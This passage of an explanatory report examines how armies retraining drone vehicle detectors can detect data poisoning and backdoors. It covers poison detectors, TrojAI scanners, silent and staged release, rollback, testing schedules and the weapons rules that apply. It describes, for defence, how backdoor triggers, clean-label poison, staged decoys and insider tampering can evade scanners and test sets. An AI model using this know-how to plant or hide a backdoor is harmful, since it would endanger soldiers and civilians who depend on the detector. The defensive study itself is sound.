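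*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) tested even lower poison rates on models that learn from pictures and captions. It measured detectors by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 50 percent. At a poison rate of 0.01 percent, simple methods that look for images with few close neighbours scored above 99 percent against a patch trigger. A detector designed for ordinary classifiers scored 28 percent.

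The neighbour methods also depended on the type of model, scoring about 97 percent against clean-label poison with one kind of image model and about 70 percent with another. Huang and colleagues suggest filtering the data with the first kind and then training whichever model the user wants. Filtering took 15 minutes on four powerful processors, but training the model used for filtering took about 100 processor-hours. A small vehicle detector would need far less processor time.

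Poison stood out in these tests because it was rare and unusual, which is also true of a vehicle that has just appeared. The filter even found an unintentional backdoor in 798 copies of similar birthday-cake pictures with the same caption. At the front, a high suspicion score justifies looking at a frame, but not deleting it automatically.

Some detectors work well against attacks with a hidden pattern even when less than 1 percent of the training data is poisoned, but others fail. The claim that detectors don't work below 1 percent is therefore wrong as a general rule. The evidence that they work is much weaker for poison without a pattern or poison spread thinly through a large class.

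### Test sets and older models

After training, the team can run the new model on a trusted, fixed test set, like the separate set used for Avengers. The test takes minutes once the set exists. It catches a broad loss of accuracy, and scoring each vehicle type separately can also show whether the model has stopped recognising a familiar one.

The test set goes stale as equipment changes, and new examples are scarce. Suppose it has 40 frames of netted carriers and the model detects the carriers in 36. The measured detection rate is 90 percent, but with so few frames the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 77 to 96 percent, even if the frames are independent. A moderate drop caused by poisoning could therefore go unnoticed.

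An army that has captured a carrier can partly solve this by hanging similar netting over it and filming it with its own drones. The filming might take a day or two, and the copied netting may differ from the enemy's, but these test pictures are especially valuable because they come from outside the frontline data, where the enemy has no influence over them.

The team doesn't know which pattern would trigger a backdoor, but it can test some obvious ones, such as discs, stripes and unit markings, on its captured carrier. A pass rules out only backdoors triggered by patterns close to those the team tried.

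The team can start comparing the new model with the previous one without labels, by running both on the same stored footage and having a person inspect the frames where they disagree. If the models disagree on 300 of 10,000 frames, the inspection takes two and a half hours at 30 seconds per frame. Some disagreements will be improvements the team wanted, such as newly detected netted carriers. Others may be new errors, such as classifying a familiar carrier as a truck.

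This comparison cannot reveal a fault that both models share. It can also miss slow poisoning like that in the experiments on network traffic. The team should also compare each new model with one from several months ago. There will be more differences to review because the front has changed, so this check takes longer.

### Retraining without one source

If the new model behaves strangely, the team can retrain it without each crew's data in turn and see whether the behaviour disappears. With 12 crews, this means 12 extra training runs, which take 36 hours on one machine or three hours on 12 machines.

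Training involves some randomness, so even two models trained on identical data differ slightly. To tell a real effect from chance, the team might do each run five times. That raises the total to 60 runs, or 180 machine-hours, plus several runs on the complete data for comparison. This is manageable for small detectors in a two-week cycle but difficult in a three-day one unless the team has many machines.

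If the team suspects a single source, it can save time by leaving out data from half the crews, checking whether the fault remains, and repeating the test on the half that seems responsible. For 12 crews this takes at most four rounds, but each round removes much more honest data than leaving out one crew would.

The results of removing one crew's footage are easy to misread when data is scarce. If one of the three crews that filmed netted carriers supplied most of the good frames, removing its footage will make the model worse. A crew that supplied poison may also have supplied the only useful examples. If two crews filmed the same convincing decoy, removing either crew's footage leaves enough false examples to preserve the error.

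Hershkovitz points out that this method, like ordinary testing, has trouble finding narrow backdoors if the team watches only overall performance. It works better for explaining a fault someone has already noticed. For example, if a pilot reports that the detector ignores a certain type of carrier, the team can rerun pictures of that carrier type through each retrained model.

### Scanning a finished model for backdoors

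A backdoor scanner examines the model instead of its training data. The largest public test of such scanners is TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes its results. Research teams received large numbers of models, some with planted backdoors, and wrote software to identify the backdoored ones. The organisers then ran the software on test models the teams had not seen.

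Weight analysis and trigger inversion did best. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters. It is quick and works best on small models when the scanner has other models for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for a small pattern that would make the model misbehave consistently. It was arguably the more successful of the two, but it needs a lot of computing and careful tuning.

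In two rounds with object detectors, a type of model close to a vehicle detector, the best trigger-inversion results were strong, with AUCs of 0.96 and 0.93. But scores depended heavily on who built the scanner. In a February 2021 round with image classifiers, three teams using trigger inversion scored 0.61, 0.90 and 0.93.

A scanner with a good AUC can still raise many false alarms. Suppose it detects 90 percent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10 percent of clean ones, and 1 in 100 releases has a backdoor. Only about 1 alarm in 12 would be real. A team that releases a model every week would get a false alarm roughly every ten weeks, and would have to decide each time whether to hold back an urgently needed update.

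Some false alarms reveal a real weakness. Reese and colleagues found that clean models can develop "natural" backdoors by learning shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. An enemy who discovered a shortcut could exploit it without having poisoned any data. The team therefore needs to judge whether the pattern the scanner found could appear on a vehicle, since that determines the danger whatever the pattern's origin.

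Scanners also have trouble with unfamiliar conditions. In TrojAI they often overfit to the models in a particular round, and changes in training settings could strongly affect them. Trigger inversion assumes that the trigger is a small, consistent pattern, so it can fail if several patterns lead to the same wrong answer. It can also fail if the pattern looks like an ordinary part of the scene, so a trigger based on new netting would probably be hard to detect.

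Weak backdoors, which work less reliably, can be harder to find, and an enemy with many vehicles might be satisfied with one that hides only some of them. In one TrojAI round with language models, four scanners perfectly separated clean models from backdoored ones, but their results varied on a few models with weak backdoors, and the worst was close to random guessing. In another round, on answering questions about text, most scanners lost little accuracy on weak backdoors.

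Scanners can also miss more attacks when the poison rate is low. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) deliberately used a low poison rate and got low detection rates for every method. At a poison rate of 10 percent, an existing scanner detected 66 to 98 percent of attacks and an improved version detected 88 to 100 percent, depending on which of four kinds of attack was used. The paper notes that the studies introducing the older scanners used much higher poison rates. Their published results may therefore be too optimistic for a pooled dataset.

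Unlike the TrojAI teams, a frontline team has the advantage of training all its own models. Between releases it could train a few dozen small detectors with known backdoors and a few dozen more on trusted data, then tune a weight scanner to tell them apart. Training 60 models at three hours each would take 180 machine-hours. The scanner could check each new release quickly, but the team would have to update the scanner whenever the model design changed.

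If a scanner finds a backdoor, the team should not count on repairing the model. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, since some of the hidden behaviour may survive. Retraining from scratch without the suspect frames is safer, if the team knows which frames to remove.

### Silent running and staged release

A new model can run beside the old one before it affects any decisions. Both process the same live video, but operators see only the old model's results. Engineers compare the two sets of results and ask pilots about the disagreements. This works well on a central server that receives many video streams. A small strike drone may not have enough computing power for two models, so the team would have to run the new one on recordings afterwards.

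A few days may not provide enough examples of a rare vehicle to test a new model. If crews film five netted carriers a day, three days yield 15. A model that finds all 15 could still have a true miss rate of up to 18 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Running the new model silently beside the old one also cannot reveal a backdoor whose trigger pattern the enemy has not yet displayed, or a carrier that both models and the operators miss.

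The next step is to release the model to a small group. If 50 of 1,000 drones receive it and the pilots report a problem, the other 950 keep the old model. The first group has to fly where the model will encounter the relevant targets, because pilots in a sector without netted carriers will have nothing unusual to report. Those pilots should also still watch the video and be able to override the software.

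CrowdStrike's faulty update of 19 July 2024 shows the kind of damage a staged release can limit. The company's security software crashed Windows computers around the world after receiving new detection rules. No attacker was involved, and the update did not change an AI model. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives the release time as 04:09 UTC and the withdrawal time as 05:27, 78 minutes later.

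CrowdStrike already released new versions of the software itself in stages, and customers could stay one or two versions behind, but it did not stage the frequent updates to the detection rules. Its staff trusted the new rules partly because an automatic validator had approved them and four earlier updates of the same kind had worked.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why the tests missed the fault. The new rule required 21 input values, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. Earlier tests and rules had accepted any value in the 21st field, so none of them made the software read it. The validator also checked rules on the false assumption that all 21 values would be supplied.

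A vehicle detector with the yellow-disc backdoor would pass its tests for a similar reason. If the same people labelled the training data and the test set, both may contain the same mistake. Several earlier releases without problems do not show that the next one is safe, especially if those releases were never exposed to the condition that causes the failure.

A staged release would have limited the damage because the crashes were immediate and obvious. CrowdStrike now releases updates to a small group first, then to gradually larger ones, and waits between groups to collect data. The same system would stop a detector that crashes or floods operators with false alarms. But a detector that misses some carriers could pass through every group without anyone noticing.

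### Going back to an older model

Rollback means returning to an earlier model after a release goes wrong. The team needs to keep that model, its training data and its test results where the people who produce new models cannot change them. Drones that can store two models could switch back immediately, while others would have to wait for their next connection or workshop visit.

CrowdStrike's case also shows that withdrawing an update does not undo its effects. Computers that came online after 05:27 were safe, but many others had already crashed. By 29 July, ten days later, about 99 percent of Windows sensors were online again. For an army, the lasting effects might include strikes on the wrong vehicles and false detections that have already entered the next training set. The team would have to remove those detections as well as withdraw the update.

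The previous model may have the same fault, and probably does if an attacker has been supplying frames for six weeks. The team can use the provenance record to find the first suspect frame and go back to a model trained before it arrived. In the running example, though, that older model would miss the netted carriers again. Commanders would have to warn pilots to search for them by eye until a repaired model is ready.

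### Schedules for three days, two weeks and three months

The author put together the schedules below from the evidence on these checks. No published trial has tested a complete schedule. Each longer schedule includes the checks in the shorter ones.

| Stage | Three days | Two weeks | Three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Verify signatures; check every frame of new equipment twice; audit 300 random labels | Add second views, a limit on each crew's share and a statistical filter | Audit 3,000 random labels; review the origin of older data |
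| After training | Run the trusted test set; compare with the previous model and one from months ago | Retrain without each major source; run a weight scan | Repeat the source tests; run several trigger-inversion scanners; film new test pictures |
| At release | Run silently for 12 hours; give the model to 5 percent of drones for 12 hours | Run silently for three days; release in two groups over three days | Run silently for two weeks; release in three groups over two weeks |
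| Rollback | Keep the last thoroughly checked model ready | Practise returning to it | Practise tracing and removing a bad batch |

The three-day schedule needs about six hours of human checking at the assumed speed, if the new batch has 40 frames of new equipment and the models disagree on 300 frames. It should catch careless labels, altered files and a sudden loss of accuracy on familiar vehicles. It leaves clean-label poison and unknown backdoors almost entirely unchecked. Twelve hours may pass without a netted carrier appearing, and the team has no time to find out which source caused a strange result. The team should use a model retrained on this schedule where a pilot can still correct it.

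Two weeks is enough time to investigate suspicious results. A second view can expose a poor decoy, and retraining without one crew's footage can show whether a fault depends on that footage. However, two weeks is not enough to determine whether several crews filmed the same convincing decoy. A quick scan may also miss a backdoor that is weak or uses a natural-looking pattern, and slow poisoning can continue undetected if the older model used for comparison is already partly poisoned.

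The three-month schedule gives the best protection against tampering, but its model may be outdated on the day of release and will not have been tested on equipment that appeared after the last data collection. Every scan can also miss a backdoor if the pattern that triggers it never appears in the tests. An insider with full access to the data store could get around many of the schedule's checks, so different people should control the training data, the test set and the provenance record.

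An army could run all three schedules at once. It would train each three-day model on the newest footage, starting from the latest model that had passed the three-month checks rather than from the previous three-day model. New frames would enter the permanent archive only after they passed the two-week checks. A poisoned batch that got through the quick checks could still affect several releases, but if the slower checks detected it, the army could leave it out of the next model. This would take more computing than continuing to fine-tune the last model, and any poison in the three-month model would reach every quick update built on it.

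## What rules and official assessments require of a retrained model

An army's testing duties come from weapons policy, safety rules and the law of war. How far these duties apply to each release of a retrained model depends on whether the release counts as a new system, a changed system or routine maintenance. US policy treats it as a changed system, which needs some testing but seldom new senior approval. British rules are broadly similar, and Ukraine's are less clear.

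### The US directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 is the US policy on autonomy in weapons. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The January 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, covers both kinds but excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons.

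The directive therefore covers a detector that guides a strike drone, but probably not the same detector if it only marks vehicles in reconnaissance video on a server. The US Navy's mine-hunting drones, the best documented case of fast retraining, are presumably outside the directive because they only search for mines.

Once a covered weapon has passed its initial operational tests, any further change must undergo "appropriate" testing to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. Retraining changes the system, so this duty seems to apply to every release. The directive calls for automated testing tools whenever feasible, which suits a weekly cycle. The need for larger tests depends on the weapon's operating states, the variables that describe its status. The Pentagon's test office can require extra tests for each new or revised state. If a change alters how the weapon moves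 between states, the whole system may need a new operational test.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) takes this to mean that a weapon needs new testing when machine learning changes its operating state. This reading is fair, but it may not help much with a vehicle detector. A drone retrained on netted carriers still searches, tracks and homes in the same way, and only classifies some objects differently. A backdoor could therefore enter the model without creating a new operating state for testers to examine. They would still have to test the change, but the directive does not specify how thoroughly.

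Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A modified weapon needs new approval only if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers them. The directive does not define "substantially". Retraining a weapon to recognize targets under new netting would probably fall within an approval that anticipated camouflage, while retraining a tank-hunting weapon to attack fuel trucks might not. A series of small updates could add up to a substantial change without any one of them requiring new approval.

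Semi-autonomous weapons and some operator-supervised defensive weapons, such as a system that protects a base against a mass drone attack, are exempt from the senior review, but the testing duty still applies to them. A Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). That statement concerns the directive's previous version, but it suggests that testing matters more than the review for most model updates.

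The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the testing rules, which are in a different section of the directive. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Pentagon must now notify Congress of any waiver.

The directive also requires tests to confirm that a weapon's algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Before fielding, officials must verify that the weapon can be reprogrammed quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

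### The revision ordered in June 2026

President Trump ordered an update of the 2023 directive in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June. The Pentagon had 90 days to issue the update and must review the directive every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. The update was still pending when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* appeared. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the 2023 rules may already be out of date.

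The memorandum requires agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and to test AI systems rigorously. It gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, including methods for keeping high-security systems compliant after deployment. These methods could finally specify what "appropriate" testing means for a weekly update. The memorandum also orders agencies to exchange data and models, which would spread a bad batch of data to other agencies.

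*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence act that would write the directive's review process into law and set criteria for testing. The act would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could help to expose poisoning, because similar reports of a missed carrier from ten units would point to a shared fault in a way that one pilot's report would not.

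The House version of the act leaves more to the Pentagon. In late October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. The Senate draft would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring that weapons work against adaptive enemies, but according to Liang, the Pentagon's budget request cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

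### British rules and Ukrainian approvals

Britain's main rulebook for military AI is JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It covers ethics, safety, security, quality and assurance across an AI system's life, according to a summary of version 1.1 in AGORA, a database of AI policies. The British guidance page *Principles into Practice*, which refers to JSP 936, treats learning during use as part of the deployment stage and calls for regular monitoring afterwards. Retraining is therefore an expected part of a system's life and does not by itself create a new system.

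The UK Ministry of Defence's general safety guidance (2026) also treats updates as changes to an existing system. It advises reassessing the risks of design changes during manufacture through a change management process. Equipment in service needs a safety case (an argument backed by evidence that it is safe enough to use) in proportion to the risk. The guidance covers all kinds of equipment, so a team would have to decide for itself what a new risk assessment should include for a detector retrained on 2,000 frames. The second part of JSP 936, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, is not available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page from the same guidance site.

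The Military Aviation Authority (2025), which regulates British military flying, writes that AI differs from ordinary software in its detailed requirements and in how engineers verify them. It cannot yet prescribe a solution "without architectural mitigation", which means designing the rest of the system to contain the AI's errors. For example, separate software could stop a drone from attacking outside a set area, whatever its detector reports. This would limit the damage from a poisoned model even if nobody had detected the poisoning.

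Ukraine's Ministry of Defence approves weapons for service through codification, which enters a product in a catalogue under a NATO stock number. The ministry simplified the procedure for drones during the war so that units could get them sooner. A stock number identifies a product, so a drone can presumably keep its number when the maker loads a new detector. It is unclear whether a retrained model ever needs new approval. If it does not, testing each release is left to the developer, the ministry's data specialists and the units that fly the drones. The rules described earlier on who may train with the ministry's data cover access and export but do not require testing.

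### Legal review of a weapon that keeps changing

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. The duty applies when the state studies, develops, acquires or adopts the weapon, with no exception for urgent need. Britain, Ukraine and Russia are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review before the military acquires or modifies a covered weapon.

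The article does not define "new". The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2006 guide to these reviews counts weapons modified after passing review as new. Applied literally to machine learning, this would require lawyers to review every weekly release. They could learn little from the changed parameters, and most updates would raise no new legal question.

It is more practical to approve a range of changes in advance. The lawyers might accept any retrained detector that detects the same types of vehicle, uses the same sensor, leaves the decision to strike with an operator and mistakes no more than a set share of civilian vehicles for military ones. A release within those limits would need only technical tests. Adding a new type of target or removing the operator would require a new legal review. Directive 3000.09 similarly exempts modified weapons that an earlier approval still covers.

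Critics of this approach can object that a poisoned model can pass the tests on which the limits depend. Suppose a staged scene teaches a detector that minivans with a certain roof rack are military trucks. If the test set contains no such minivan, the measured error stays within the limit, although the weapon would now endanger some civilians. Lawyers conducting a new legal review would also miss the problem if they relied on the same test results. Weapons that learn during use are even harder to assess, because their behaviour can change after the last test. If a frontline team retrains on a server and then releases a fixed model, somebody can at least stop the model before its release.

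### Which duties reach the training data

Directive 3000.09 mentions neither poisoning nor training data, though several of its duties could cover them, depending on how officials interpret the wording. The June memorandum defines AI security as protection across the whole "AI technology stack" and lists data pipelines and labelling systems as parts of that stack.

| Rule | Duty | Does it reach the training data? |
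|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Use data sources that relevant staff can audit | Probably, since an audit needs provenance records |
| Directive 3000.09 | Monitor changes in data inputs that could cause failures | Partly, if "inputs" includes more than live sensor data |
| Directive 3000.09 | Make AI resilient to adversarial attacks and spoofing | Possibly, though a team could test only for evasion |
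| Directive 3000.09 | Test changes for loss of safety features | No, it concerns performance |
| June 2026 memorandum | Protect integrity across the technology stack | Yes |
| British safety guidance | Assess risks again after a design change | Only if the assessor considers poisoning |
| Article 36 | Determine whether using the weapon would be lawful | No, it concerns the weapon's use and effects |

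A team can meet a performance duty with a good test score. Even then, a duty to protect the data could require it to show where the 40 frames of netted carriers came from and who labelled them. JSP 936's requirements on quality and security allow similar questions, but none of these duties would stop a convincing decoy.

### The case for testing less in wartime

Governments are pressing for speed. As defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov set Ukraine the aim of beating Russia in every technological cycle. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 lists testing and certification among the obstacles to fast deployment, and it creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The testing duties in Directive 3000.09 are department policy, so the board might be able to waive them. The Senate's plan to put those duties into law therefore matters more in practice.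 In November, Hegseth also issued guidance to shorten the approval of counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

A country fighting for survival has good reasons to accept less testing. Until the new model is released, its soldiers depend on an old one that everybody knows is failing. Suppose crews fly over 30 netted carriers a week, and the old detector finds 30 percent of them while the new one finds 80 percent. Two more weeks of testing would mean missing 30 more carriers, some of which would go on to kill people. That loss is certain, while a poisoning attack may never have happened, and the extra tests might not find it anyway. Waiting can also lose a position for good, while the army can correct an ordinary error in the next release.

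This argument works well for faults that appear gradually or affect a few drones, but less well for a fault that every unit shares, because the enemy can choose when to exploit it. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the new model contains a backdoor, and the enemy saves it for an offensive in which 600 marked carriers advance in one day. A sound model would find 480 of them, and the backdoored one would find none. The average loss is 5 percent of 480, or 24 detections, which nearly cancels the 30 gained by releasing early. If the extra tests would catch only half of such backdoors, waiting preserves only 12 detections on average, and early release is clearly better.

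However, an average is the same whether the model misses 480 carriers in one day or over a year. Units can absorb scattered misses, but they could lose the front line if they miss an entire armoured attack. An untested drone motor might fail on any given flight, but it would not fail on every drone at a moment the enemy chose, as a poisoned model could.

An army can reduce this risk without delaying every release. It could give the new model to most units while some in each sector keep a detector trained without the latest footage. Those units would normally find fewer netted carriers, but a backdoor planted in the latest footage could not affect their detector.

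### Expert judgement and the missing field tests

Hershkovitz advises those responsible for military and government AI to assume that some poisoning will occur and to prepare procedures for working under uncertainty. The goal is to know where data came from, how much confidence it deserves and what to do when that confidence proves misplaced. He also recommends exercises that test how people behave when an AI system's results are plausible but unreliable. A drone unit, for example, could spend a week practising searching by eye.

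The memorandum's advice is a planning judgement, not an estimate of how often poisoning happens. Its four highlighted cases concern the chatbot Tay, Wikipedia and a large image dataset, the Pravda network, and a study of drug doses, and none involves a military detector. The advice is still sensible, because a unit that can work without a trustworthy model is also better prepared for drift and accidental labelling errors.

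Interest in using poisoning as a weapon is easier to document. In the Lieber Institute article, Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argues that poisoning could qualify as covert action under US law, which requires a presidential finding and notice to Congress. He considers recruiting an engineer on the enemy's side the most effective method, though also the riskiest. An army that worries mainly about paint and netting would miss the threat from a recruited engineer.

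Conti also acknowledges that poisoning might only make misidentification more likely, and that an enemy might keep using a damaged system. If that system then killed civilians, the enemy could blame the United States. Conti states that China and Russia are developing defences but gives no evidence of any actual operation. The article shows that a military lawyer has considered poisoning seriously enough to work out a legal basis for it, but does not show that the United States has adopted the idea.

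DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has started a programme that could replace some of this judgement with measurements. SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) aims to build a permanent team that attacks the military's own AI systems in realistic exercises. It focuses on autonomous ground and air vehicles close to deployment, and the attacks it considers include data poisoning and physical patches designed to fool a model. In its 2025 announcement of the programme, DARPA described the risks to AI on the battlefield as largely unknown and reported no test results.

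Retraining would quickly make such results outdated. If SABER's team spent a month attacking one detector, a force with a weekly cycle would have replaced it four times before the report was ready. The team could learn more by attacking the retraining process itself, for example with a staged-scene trial like the one described earlier. A weakness in how people choose and label frames would probably outlast any single model.
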